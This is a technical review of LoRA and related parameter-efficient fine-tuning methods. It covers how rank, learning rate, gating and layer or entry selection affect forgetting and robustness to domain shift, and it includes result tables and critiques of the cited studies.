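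The number of intruders is a rough guide at best. *VeFA* (2025), which proposes another PEFT method, reports that a layer can have a moderate number of intruders that together carry a large part of the update, or many that carry little of it. All these experiments also measure only retention. A model that still predicts its pre-training text well might fail to recognise a sketch of an object it learned from photographs, so the benefits under domain shift have yet to be shown.

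### Learning rate and training length

With the same adapter design, a model can forget a lot or a little depending on the learning rate. Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI at rank 8 with several learning rates. After five passes through the data, the models had similar accuracy on the task, but those trained at higher rates had more intruders and had forgotten more. In this experiment, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97. Rank and parameter count were the same throughout, so neither can explain the differences. At rates below the tested range, however, models learned slowly and had difficulty reaching the best accuracy.

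Comparisons between ranks often change the learning rate too. The main RoBERTa experiments used an α of twice the rank and kept the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024, so the learning rate was 0.0012 at rank 1 but about 0.000019 at rank 64. The greater forgetting at low ranks therefore can't be attributed to rank alone, although adjusting the learning rate is reasonable because the same rate may not suit every rank.

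The choice of α matters for the same reason. With α fixed at 8 instead, high-rank LoRA had many more intruder dimensions and forgot more, even though accuracy on the new tasks was about the same. A rank-768 update then used fewer than 100 effective directions, compared with over 400 for full fine-tuning. Raising the rank without adjusting α may therefore produce an update that behaves much like a low-rank one.

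Learning rates also affect the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues, who found that LoRA forgot less while learning code, used the learning rate that worked best on the new task. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces their pattern when rates are chosen this way. At lower rates, full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less, and the paper reports that there was always some fully fine-tuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. In its GPT-2 experiments, where both methods used the same optimizer as pre-training, full fine-tuning generally had the better trade-off. The result may not hold when the optimizer changes after pre-training, but it is strong evidence that LoRA does not inherently forget less.

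*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier work that found LoRA's accuracy more sensitive to the learning rate than that of full fine-tuning, and notes that LoRA's two matrices train best at different rates. A study that tries only one rate for each method could therefore understate how well LoRA learns, overstate how much full fine-tuning forgets, or both.

Training length has a similar effect. As training went on, intruder dimensions grew stronger and ranked higher among the matrix's strongest directions. Training on more of the MNLI data also produced more of them at rank 8, but hardly changed their number at rank 1. This makes two adapters of equal rank hard to compare if one was trained on ten times as many examples.

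For domain shift, the learning rate may matter less than it does for retention. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model with LoRA on DomainNet's real photographs at four learning rates, the highest 50 times the lowest, and tested it on the other styles. OOD accuracy differed between the rates early in training but converged by the end. They used only one fine-tuning method and trained on only one image style, so the result doesn't rule out larger effects for a model like CLIP, which has more robustness to lose.

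### Simple features and familiar features

Low rank might also affect which features a model learns to rely on. According to *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning favours simple features whatever the task (simplicity bias), while LoRA favours features that were already common in the pre-training data (similarity bias).

Whether either bias helps under domain shift depends on which features remain reliable. Suppose a model is trained to separate seabirds from land birds, and every seabird in the training photographs has blue water behind it. Background colour is the simpler clue, but the model already learned bird shapes in pre-training. If the test photographs show seabirds on a harbour wall, a model that relies on shape will do better, so LoRA has the advantage in this case.

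The reverse can also happen. Suppose a factory prints a small dot on every faulty part, and in the training photographs all the faulty parts happen to be bolts and all the good ones nuts. The dot is a simple clue that was rare in pre-training, while the shape of a bolt is familiar. Once faulty nuts appear, the dot still identifies faulty parts but the shape no longer does, so full fine-tuning should do better.

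A simple model makes the condition exact. Let both clues predict the label perfectly in training. On shifted inputs, let the familiar clue be right with probability p_f and the simple clue with probability p_s. If a model follows the familiar clue on a fraction q of inputs and the simple clue on the rest, its OOD accuracy is

q · p_f + (1 − q) · p_s

and LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning is

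(q_LoRA − q_full) · (p_f − p_s)

With invented values of 0.8 for q_LoRA and 0.3 for q_full, LoRA's OOD accuracy is 15 points higher than full fine-tuning's if the familiar clue is right 90% of the time and the simple clue 60%. If those two percentages are swapped, it is 15 points lower. The biases are the same in both cases, and ID accuracy is 100%, so an ID test would not show which method is more robust.

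The advantage disappears when a single feature is both simple and familiar, as colour often is, because both methods then tend to use it and succeed or fail together. Neither bias helps when the task needs a feature that is complex and unfamiliar.

Similarity bias might also help explain why LoRA did better in the CLIP study than in the DomainNet study, if CLIP's familiar features are less affected by a change of style than those of the other network. This is a guess, since neither study measured which features its models relied on.

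### What theory says about rank

Statistical theory has begun to address how to choose the rank, though only for data from a single source. Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, a preprint from July, studies how much worse a trained LoRA model is than the best possible one. With n training examples, a d by d weight matrix and rank r, this excess error grows roughly in proportion to

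rd / n

provided that r is at least r\*, the rank that the task really needs. Below r\*, the model can't represent the right correction, and no amount of data removes the error. Above it, ordinary training fills the spare directions with noise. Using rank 64 when rank 8 would do should make the excess error about eight times as large.

In 168 training runs with two small text models, validation loss fell and then rose as the rank increased. The rise was statistically significant in two of the three combinations of model and task. But in Biderman and colleagues' experiments, coding scores were still higher at rank 256 than at rank 64, so if the theory applies there, learning to code must need a high rank.

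The results rest on strong assumptions, including that some low-rank update is exactly right and that the error curves upward in every direction around it. One of the theorems also seems to be misstated. It gives rd/n as a lower bound on the error of any method with a rank limit of r, even when the task needs only rank r\*. A later theorem in the same preprint gives a method that achieves r\*d/n, which is lower whenever r is larger than r\*. The proof of the first theorem constructs targets of rank r, so it supports the bound only for tasks that need the full rank r.

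Arunan J lists LoRA's sample complexity under distribution shift as an open problem and asks how the best rank changes when the fine-tuning data differ from the pre-training data. A theory of robustness would also have to cover the shift between the fine-tuning data and the inputs the model receives in use. Noise in the spare directions might do more harm on those inputs, but the theorem neither proves nor excludes this.

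## Does switching on only some adapter blocks help?

A low rank limits how many directions the change to each weight matrix can take, but plain LoRA still changes every matrix that has an adapter block. Another option is to adapt only a few matrices and leave the rest as they were after pre-training. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues ran their CLIP and DINO experiments mainly to test one such method, Selective LoRA, which gives each adapter block a learned on/off switch. After training on ImageNet, only 3 to 9 of the 144 adapter blocks in CLIP were still on.

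Training sets each block's switch to on or off, and the setting then stays the same for every input. A model tuned on photographs uses the same few adapter blocks when it receives a pencil drawing, so Selective LoRA can't revert to the original model when an input looks unfamiliar. If it makes a model more robust, it must do so by changing less of the model for all inputs.

### How the gate works

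Wallingford, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of gate in *Task Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Task Learning*, as part of a method called TAPS. They wanted one network to serve many tasks without storing a full copy of the weights for each. ResNet-50, an image network with 53 convolutional layers, offers 2⁵³ possible choices of layers to retrain, about 9 quadrillion, so nobody could try them all. TAPS learns the choice during training instead. Each layer gets a score s and its own weight change δw:

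w = w₀ + I(s) · δw, where I(s) = 1 if s ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

Wallingford and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.1. Across five image tasks, TAPS changed about a quarter of the layers and averaged 85.4%, compared with 86.2% for full fine-tuning. The new parameters for each task still came to about 61% of the network's size, so TAPS saved less storage than you might expect from the share of layers it changed. Retraining the network's last layers instead, with about the same number of parameters, gave 82.6%, so learning which layers to change added almost 3 points.

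TAPS prevents forgetting only in the sense that it keeps the original weights, so a user who returns to an old task can switch off the new layers and recover the old model exactly. Wallingford and colleagues did not measure how well the model still performed on other tasks with the new layers on. They tested on DomainNet, but only on styles that were in the training data, so their results don't measure robustness to domain shift.

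Selective LoRA applies the same gate to adapter blocks, with a LoRA update in place of δw:

W = W₀ + I(s) · BA

Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on the scores, summed over all the blocks:

L_total = L_task + λ Σ |s|

The penalty pushes every score towards zero, so a block stays on only if it helps the task enough to outweigh the penalty. A larger λ therefore leaves fewer blocks on. TAPS uses the same penalty but divides the sum by the number of layers, so the values of λ in the two papers aren't comparable.

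### One training step

Gradient descent can't adjust the scores directly. Raising a score from 0.05 to 0.06 leaves the gate off and the model unchanged, so the true slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold. Both methods work around this with a straight-through gradient. The model runs with each gate fully on or fully off, but the training step calculates the slope for the score as if the formula were W₀ + s · BA. The task's contribution to that slope is

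g = Σ (∂L_task/∂W)ⱼₖ · (BA)ⱼₖ

summed over all the entries of the matrix. It is negative when a stronger correction from this block would reduce the loss.

Here is one step for three blocks, with invented numbers. The threshold is 0.1, λ is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Block | Score before | Gate before | Slope from the task | Slope from the penalty | Score after | Gate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
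| 1 | 0.30 | on | −0.9 | +0.3 | 0.36 | on |
| 2 | 0.11 | on | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.09 | off |
| 3 | 0.06 | off | −0.8 | +0.3 | 0.11 | on |

For block 1, the new score is 0.30 − 0.1 × (−0.9 + 0.3) = 0.36. Block 2 helps the task too little to offset the penalty, so it turns off and its whole correction disappears at once. Block 3 was off, but its score still received a slope from the task, and it turns back on.

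In the same step, A and B change as usual in blocks 1 and 2 but not in block 3, because its closed gate multiplies their gradients by zero. Every block therefore has to start switched on. LoRA starts B at zero, so if a block started switched off, BA would be zero and its gate would get no gradient from the task loss. The closed gate would also keep A and B from changing, so the block would never turn on.

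The score decides only whether a block is on, so a block with a score of 0.36 acts no more strongly than one with a score of 0.11. The penalty also doesn't limit the size of BA in the blocks that stay on. Having few active blocks therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in the model's outputs, and neither does a low rank.

Users also can't choose the number of active blocks in advance. They can only adjust λ and see how many remain, a limitation that Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues acknowledge. The number also depends on the form of the penalty. When they tuned DINO on CIFAR-100 at rank 128, the usual penalty left 9.7% of the blocks on, and a penalty on the squared scores left 11.1%. A third version, which no longer applies once a score falls below the threshold, left 22.2%, perhaps because a block that has only just turned off can easily turn back on. Compared with the usual penalty, this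 version gave slightly higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 (88.0% against 87.3%) and slightly lower accuracy on ImageNet after tuning (86.3% against 86.7%).

### Accuracy on shifted images

Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues tuned CLIP on ImageNet at seven ranks, with and without the gate, using λ = 1. In the table, "shifted" is the average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. CLIP scores 68.30% on ImageNet and 58.70% on the shifted sets before fine-tuning, and 82.53% and 59.38% after full fine-tuning with FLYP.

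| Rank | Blocks on with the gate | ImageNet: plain LoRA | ImageNet: gated LoRA | Shifted: plain LoRA | Shifted: gated LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1% | 79.97% | 79.15% | 60.43% | 60.42% |
| 8 | 2.1% | 80.38% | 79.26% | 60.36% | 60.11% |
| 16 | 2.8% | 80.81% | 79.73% | 60.70% | 60.44% |
| 32 | 3.5% | 81.33% | 80.35% | 60.79% | 60.99% |
| 64 | 4.9% | 81.74% | 81.01% | 59.93% | 60.85% |
| 128 | 6.3% | 81.77% | 81.84% | 57.95% | 60.28% |
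| 256 | 5.6% | 81.59% | 82.31% | 53.81% | 59.67% |

Up to rank 32, the gate made almost no difference under domain shift and lowered the ImageNet score by about one point. At rank 128 it added 2.3 points on shifted images, and at rank 256 it added 5.9.

The large gains at high rank overstate the benefit of gating, because they are measured against a poor model. Plain LoRA did worse at rank 256 than at rank 64 on both ImageNet and shifted images, so there is no reason to use it at rank 256. At each method's best rank, plain LoRA reaches 60.79% under shift and gated LoRA reaches 60.99%.

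That gap of 0.2 points could easily be chance. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. They posted the paper as a preprint in January 2025, and no revised version or independent replication seems to have appeared since.

At rank 256, the gate helped most on the images least like the training data. It raised accuracy from 38.6% to 48.9% on ImageNet-A and from 64.0% to 72.2% on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R, but only from 71.4% to 72.9% on ImageNet-V2. Across the four sets other than ImageNet-V2, the gated model averaged 56.4%, still below the 57.9% that CLIP scored before fine-tuning.

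### Retention in CLIP

The gate did more for CLIP's other abilities. The next table gives average accuracy on nine other image classification datasets and a score for matching pictures with captions. That score averages eight figures from MS-COCO and Flickr30k, two sets of captioned photographs. For each set, the figures show how often a correct match ranked first and how often one ranked in the top five, both for captions given a picture and for pictures given a caption.

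| Model | Other classification tasks: plain | Other classification tasks: gated | Matching: plain | Matching: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 64.1% | 65.9% | 63.2% | 67.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 62.4% | 65.2% | 60.4% | 64.7% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 59.5% | 63.1% | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 51.4% | 61.5% | 49.4% | 59.0% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 37.4% | 55.4% | 32.7% | 54.3% |
| Untouched CLIP | 66.8% | – | 68.3% | – |
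| Full fine-tuning (FLYP) | 52.8% | – | 49.8% | – |

Gated LoRA scored higher than plain LoRA on both measures at all seven ranks. This consistency is harder to attribute to chance than a single small difference would be. At rank 8, the gated model gained 11 points on ImageNet and lost about one point on each measure of retention.

Retention still fell as the rank rose. The paper's introduction says the method limits the drop in zero-shot performance to at most 5.73%, but its results don't support this. For the rank-128 model, accuracy on the other classification tasks fell by 5.3 points and the matching score by 9.3.

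As with LoRA and full fine-tuning, a model can forget less simply because it learned less. The gate usually lowered ImageNet accuracy, so part of its benefit might be available from plain LoRA at a lower rank. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues don't make this comparison, but one can pair up models from their results that have nearly equal ImageNet accuracy:

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted | Other classification tasks | Matching |
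|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, rank 4 | 79.97% | 60.43% | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| Gated, rank 16 | 79.73% | 60.44% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Plain, rank 8 | 80.38% | 60.36% | 64.1% | 63.2% |
| Gated, rank 32 | 80.35% | 60.99% | 65.2% | 64.7% |
| Plain, rank 16 | 80.81% | 60.70% | 64.2% | 62.3% |
| Gated, rank 64 | 81.01% | 60.85% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Plain, rank 64 | 81.74% | 59.93% | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| Gated, rank 128 | 81.84% | 60.28% | 61.5% | 59.0% |

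Gated LoRA's advantage in retention shrinks to between one and two points in three of the pairs. In the remaining pair, plain LoRA at rank 16 does better on the other classification tasks than gated LoRA at rank 64. Lowering the rank therefore gives most of the gate's benefit.

The gate is more useful when ImageNet accuracy matters most. At rank 256, gated LoRA scored 82.31%, higher than plain LoRA at any rank and within about 0.2 points of full fine-tuning. It also kept 2.6 points more than full fine-tuning on the other classification tasks and 4.5 points more on matching.

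It isn't clear how much of the learning took place in the few active blocks. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues froze the layers of both transformers but trained CLIP's remaining parameters in the plain and gated runs. A run with every gate off would have shown how much those parameters contribute. Such contributions can be large. In TAPS, Wallingford and colleagues always retrained the batch normalisation parameters, which rescale values inside the network. Retraining these alone raised average accuracy on their five tasks from 67.2% to 79.1%, and retraining the selected layers as well added another 6.3 points.

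### The gate adds little to DoRA

The same experiment with DoRA gave a different result:

| Rank | Shifted: plain DoRA | Shifted: gated DoRA | Other classification tasks: plain | Other classification tasks: gated | Matching: plain | Matching: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.25% | 59.82% | 65.1% | 67.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| 32 | 60.65% | 60.70% | 64.3% | 65.3% | 63.1% | 64.5% |
| 128 | 60.83% | 60.88% | 63.1% | 61.8% | 61.1% | 60.9% |
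| 256 | 60.88% | 60.69% | 61.8% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 59.9% |

Plain DoRA stayed accurate on shifted images even at rank 256, so the gate had no lost accuracy to recover. The gate improved retention at low ranks but not overall at high ranks, the reverse of its effect on LoRA. At high ranks, switching from LoRA to DoRA helped more than adding the gate to LoRA. At rank 256, plain DoRA beat gated LoRA by 1.2 points under domain shift and by 6.4 points on the other classification tasks, but scored 0.5 points lower on ImageNet.

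So high rank alone doesn't explain why plain LoRA did so badly at rank 256, but the size of the update may. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues used one learning rate for all their CLIP runs, and their formula for LoRA omits the usual factor α/r, which shrinks the update as the rank grows. If their code also omitted it, a rank-256 update could have become far larger than a rank-4 one. This would have affected DoRA less, because DoRA rescales every column to a trained length however large BA becomes.

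This is only a guess, since the paper gives no value for α. If it is right, turning off blocks partly compensates for updates that were too large, and a smaller α or a lower learning rate might have worked as well. The experiment did not include either.

### DINO and the comparison with random blocks

The DINO experiments measure retention only, using the model's score on 100 ImageNet classes, which was 87.2% before fine-tuning. They follow a set-up from Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues (2024), who had found in *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning of Self-supervised ViTs without Catastrophic Forgetting* that LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on new domains. These are the results of training on CIFAR-100:

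| Method | Blocks on | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA, rank 256 | 100% | 88.4% | 83.1% |
| Gated LoRA, rank 256, λ = 0.1 | 44.4% | 88.6% | 84.6% |
| Gated LoRA, rank 256, λ = 0.5 | 22.2% | 88.2% | 85.8% |
| Gated LoRA, rank 256, λ = 1 | 15.3% | 87.8% | 86.1% |
| Plain LoRA, rank 16 | 100% | 87.8% | 86.2% |

At rank 256, a stronger penalty steadily improved retention and eventually reduced accuracy on the new task somewhat. But plain LoRA at rank 16 matched the most heavily penalised model on both tests with fewer parameters, because that model's 11 active blocks each had rank 256. The best gated model, at rank 64 with λ = 0.5, did somewhat better than either, scoring 88.4% on CIFAR-100 and 86.3% on ImageNet with a sixth of its blocks on.

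At rank 128, the gate lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.5 points and raised the ImageNet score by 1.2 points, on average across the six new datasets. Most of the ImageNet gain came from two datasets, food photographs and textures. After training on food, the ImageNet score was 80.5% with plain LoRA and 84.1% with the gate. After training on textures, it was 85.3% with plain LoRA and 87.0% with the gate, which switched on only two blocks. However, the gate also lowered accuracy on textures by 1.3 points. On pets, where plain LoRA had not lowered the ImageNet score, the gate lowered it by 0.5 points.

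The gate also had little room to help with a larger DINO model. After training on CIFAR-100, plain LoRA scored 87.7% on ImageNet, compared with 87.8% before fine-tuning, and the gate raised this to 88.0% at best.

To find out whether the choice of blocks matters, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues trained DINO on CIFAR-100 at rank 16 with randomly chosen blocks and compared them with an equal number of learned ones:

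| Active blocks | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5, chosen by the gate | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| 5, chosen at random | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| 10, chosen by the gate | 87.0% | 86.6% |
| 10, chosen at random | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| All 72 (plain LoRA) | 87.8% | 86.2% |

The paper's table gives the larger selection as 22.2% of the blocks, which would be 16. This is probably a misprint, because the text gives 13.8%, or 10 blocks, and the detailed results in the appendix match the text.

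Models with randomly chosen blocks scored about 2 points lower on CIFAR-100 but forgot only slightly more. This suggests that any protection comes from having few active blocks, and that choosing them well mainly helps the new task. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues accept this and note that their method doesn't look for the blocks that matter most for forgetting.

However, plain LoRA at rank 16 lost only one point on ImageNet, so neither selection had much forgetting to prevent. Comparing them at rank 256, where plain LoRA lost 4 points, would be a better test of what prevents forgetting.

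The learned blocks may also have done better on CIFAR-100 partly because they were bigger. A block on a feedforward matrix has 2.5 times as many parameters as a block on an attention matrix, and the gate tended to select feedforward blocks. Random selection gives mostly attention blocks, because each layer has four of them and only two feedforward blocks.

### Random masks in a language model

No published study seems to have tested Selective LoRA's gate on a language model. *WeightLoRA* (2026) selects which LoRA blocks to keep in several language models, and *JumpLoRA* (2026) uses learned thresholds to set individual entries of the update to zero, but their selection rules differ from Selective LoRA's.

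An experiment on individual entries is relevant to the comparison with random blocks. In *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B on five subjects in turn: code, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing. They used LoRA at rank 16 and trained only 10% of the entries in its B matrices. One version trained the entries with the largest gradients on 64 general examples, and the other trained entries picked at random. Both selections stayed fixed throughout.

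After training on the final subject, the model's loss on the four earlier subjects had risen by an average of 0.449 with gradient-based block selection and 0.294 with random selection. The model forgot less with random selection in all seven repeated runs. About four-fifths of the difference came from medicine, and there was no reliable difference in law.

Gradient-based selection fitted each subject better at the time of training, so random selection may have forgotten less partly because it learned less. The accuracy results on medicine and law were also inconclusive, and random selection might have been as much as 4.8 percentage points worse.

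As in the DINO result, the informed choice improved learning without a clear benefit for retention. In an earlier comparison, Sun and colleagues also found less forgetting with either kind of mask than when all of LoRA's parameters were trained. But these masks spread the changes across many matrices, whereas Selective LoRA leaves most matrices unchanged, so the result may not apply to whole blocks. The experiment also didn't test domain shift.

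### Which blocks stay on?

Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues attached six adapter blocks to every layer, one for each of the query, key, value and output matrices in the attention mechanism and one for each of the two feedforward matrices. In CLIP, the gate mostly switched on blocks in the later layers of the image encoder and rarely switched on any in the text encoder. In DINO, the active blocks were spread across the layers. In both models, the gate most often switched on the block for the first feedforward matrix.

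They suggest that the gate selects feedforward blocks more often than attention blocks because feedforward blocks have more parameters. Every block adds the same penalty, so a larger block offers more capacity for it. But size can't be the whole reason, because the gate selected the second feedforward matrix less often than the first, although the two are the same size in these models.

TAPS further weakens the explanation. When Wallingford and colleagues applied it to an image Transformer, it mostly adapted the attention matrices and left the feedforward matrices alone, even though those hold more weights. The preferred location may depend on the pre-trained model, the new task or the form of the update, so adapting only the first feedforward matrix would be a risky general rule.

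### Faster inference, but only for unmerged adapters

Activating fewer blocks can also reduce the computation needed to run the model. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues report that at rank 256 the gate sped up inference by a factor of about 2.9 for LoRA and 5 for DoRA, based on counts of arithmetic operations rather than measured running time. These speedups apply only when the adapter stays separate from the original weights.

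*BaLoRA* (2026), which presents a Bayesian version of LoRA, describes the usual practice of merging the finished update into the weights. Once the update is merged, the gate saves nothing. Separate adapters are useful when many tasks share one model and users need to switch between them quickly.

The 2.9-times saving for LoRA looks high, even for separate adapters. In a Transformer layer 768 wide, the six adapted matrices hold about 7.1 million weights, and rank-256 blocks on all of them add about 3.5 million. Multiplying the input by A and then by B should therefore increase the work by about half, so removing nearly all the blocks should make the layer about 1.5 times faster. The larger saving would be easier to explain if the code multiplied B and A into a full matrix on every pass, which is an inefficient way to run an unmerged adapter.

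## How else can one choose where to adapt?

Selective LoRA uses only the fine-tuning data to learn which adapter blocks to keep. If those data are photographs, they can't show which blocks should change for drawings. Other methods use different information, such as labelled examples from the new domain or the model's behaviour before training.

### Matching the layers to a known shift

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, took image models that already worked on one source of data and trained them further on a small labelled set from another. They retrained one group of layers at a time, froze the rest, and compared the results with retraining everything. The best group depended on the kind of shift:

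| Shift | No further training | All layers | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% (first) |
| New kinds of object within familiar categories (Entity-30) | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% (middle) |
| Hair colour no longer linked to gender (CelebA) | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% (last) |
| Labels in reverse order (CIFAR-Flip) | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% (last) |

For example, suppose a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, and the first layer multiplies its input by W. Replacing W with WA⁻¹ undoes the corruption exactly, so no later layer has to change. Retraining the later layers on a small dataset could damage weights that were already right.

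To test this idea under control, Lee and colleagues damaged the model instead of changing the images. They added noise to the weights of one part of a small CIFAR-10 network, then retrained each part in turn:

| Part retrained | Noise in first group | Noise in second group | Noise in third group | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second group | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
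| Third group | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Everything | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Retraining only the damaged part beat retraining everything by 4.7 points when the noise was in the first group. In the other three cases the difference was less than a point. Retraining the wrong part lowered the score by up to 65 points, so retraining everything is safer when it is unclear which part is damaged.

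These experiments concern adaptation to a known shift. Lee and colleagues trained on some labelled images from the new domain, used others to decide when to stop training, and tested on the rest. Someone who wants robustness to an unknown shift has no such images, so they can't try each group of layers. There may be no single right choice, because different shifts favoured different layers.

Trying every group also takes a separate training run for each. A rule that takes less compute divides the size of each weight matrix's gradient by the size of its weights, and gives matrices with a higher ratio a higher learning rate. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but on the reversed labels it reached 87.7%, below the 93.8% from retraining the last layer. The rule also needs labelled target data.

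Restricting which layers can change can matter even more without labels. In another experiment, the model adjusted its weights after each test image to make its own predictions more confident, and kept the changes. On corrupted ImageNet images, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8% when every layer could change, but rose to 49.0% when only the first group of layers could.

### Scoring layers before training

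AdaLoRA (2023) introduced selection into LoRA by varying the rank across layers. As *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) explains, AdaLoRA writes each update as a singular value decomposition and removes the less important singular values, leaving more rank for the layers that matter most. Some Bayesian versions of LoRA also learn their ranks.

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, choose whole layers of a language model before training starts. Their method, Adaptive-LoRA, has four steps:

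1. Run the original model on an input and record the probability p of its most likely next token.
2. For each layer, set the attention output to zero and record the new probability of that token, p_A. Then restore it, set the feedforward output to zero and record p_M.
3. Give the layer the score |p − p_A| + |p − p_M|, averaged over the inputs.
4. Train LoRA on the k layers with the highest scores.

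For example, if p is 0.60 and falls to 0.45 without the layer's attention and to 0.20 without its feedforward part, the layer scores 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55. By default, the method uses 30 unlabelled inputs, which take 20 to 62 seconds on one GPU.

Adaptive-LoRA used 250 inputs to select 8 of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B and averaged 59.1% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 56.9% for LoRA on every layer. The gain disappeared in larger models. Both methods scored 82.5% with Qwen3-8B, and Adaptive-LoRA was 0.2 points behind with Qwen3-32B. With Qwen2.5-3B the average gain was 1.9 points, but most of it came from one test, PIQA, on which LoRA on every layer scored 60.6% at rank 16 but 76.0% at rank 8 and 74.2% at rank 32. Without PIQA, the gain was about 0.3 points.

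Zuo and colleagues also compared their scores with simpler ways of choosing layers in a 36-layer model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Layers adapted | Highest scores | First layers | Last layers | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.11 | 17.32 | 19.79 | 19.48 |
| 12 | 12.32 | 14.06 | 15.00 | 16.42 |
| 24 | 7.91 | 7.92 | 9.07 | 8.36 |
| 28 | 6.97 | 6.55 | 8.04 | 7.30 |
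| 36 (all) | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

The scores were clearly useful at 12 layers. At 8 and 24, adapting the first layers did almost as well as using the scores, and at 28 it did better. Adapting every layer gave by far the lowest perplexity, so it is hard to argue that leaving layers out improves learning in general.

A high score means that the model relies on a layer, but that layer may already suit the new task. Zeroing an early layer also disturbs every later layer, which could raise the early layer's score even if it doesn't need to change. In a speed test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, excluding the first half of the layers from selection raised perplexity by only 0.6% on code and 1.8% on English instructions, so adapting the high-scoring early layers was not essential for learning either task.

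Zuo and colleagues did not test the trained models on unfamiliar inputs. The closest experiment changed the data used for scoring. When they trained Qwen-3B on English instructions, they reported accuracy of 75.2% with layers scored on the same kind of data, 73.5% with layers scored on code, and 70.2% with randomly chosen layers. The scores therefore carry over to some extent between datasets, but the experiment doesn't show whether the adapted model is robust.

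### Choosing individual entries of LoRA's matrices

Sehanobish and Lovering make a much finer selection. They freeze LoRA's matrix A and train only k entries of B across the whole model. To choose them, they calculate the gradient g of each entry on about 50 training examples and use one of two scores:

S = |(1/N) Σ g|  and  F = (1/N) Σ g²

S favours entries that most examples would push in the same direction, while F favours entries with large gradients whatever their sign. For example, an entry with gradients of 1 and 1 on two examples has S = 1 and F = 1, but an entry with gradients of 2 and −2 has S = 0 and F = 4. Scoring takes under 10 seconds, and the selection of the k highest-scoring entries stays fixed during training.

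The choice mattered little in most tests of supervised training, where a model learns from example answers. It mattered a great deal with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to a question and rewards the better ones:

| Model and test | Training | Before | Random entries | S | F | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, seven general tests | Supervised | 70.9% | 71.1% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
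| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA Diamond | Supervised | 31.6% | 41.1% | 43.3% | 31.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | GRPO | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | GRPO | 53.6% | 55.2% | 74.8% | 76.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | GRPO | 82.9% | 83.4% | 86.2% | 85.9% | 86.4% |

Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference to how closely successive gradients align. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 under supervised training and 0.04 under GRPO. Almost any set of entries makes steady progress when gradients align, but otherwise the changes to most entries cancel out and only a few entries keep moving in one direction.

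For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the paper's text doesn't match the results above. The text reports that informed selection beats random selection by about 10 points, but in the results S beats random by 2 points and F trails it by 10.

The out-of-distribution tests all concern mathematics. After GRPO training on the MATH dataset, Qwen2.5-3B scored 74.4% on GSM8K with 50,000 entries chosen by F, and 73.8% with full LoRA. The difference is about eight of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and could easily be chance. On AMC 2023, the scores were 14 out of 40 (35.0%) with F and 13 out of 40 (32.5%) with full LoRA. On this evidence, training fewer than 1% of the adapter's parameters transferred as well as training all of them, but no better.

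Transfer in the other direction gave a much larger difference. After training on GSM8K, the 3B model with full LoRA scored 34.2% on MATH-500, about 15 points lower than before training. With 10,000 entries chosen by S, it scored 53.8%, slightly above the original model. The two trained models had similar accuracy on GSM8K (71.9% and 70.6%), so the sparse one did not keep its MATH-500 accuracy merely by learning less. But full LoRA raised the 7B model's MATH-500 score by 11 points. Sehanobish and Lovering suggest that sparse training helps most when the model is small or the training task is narrow.

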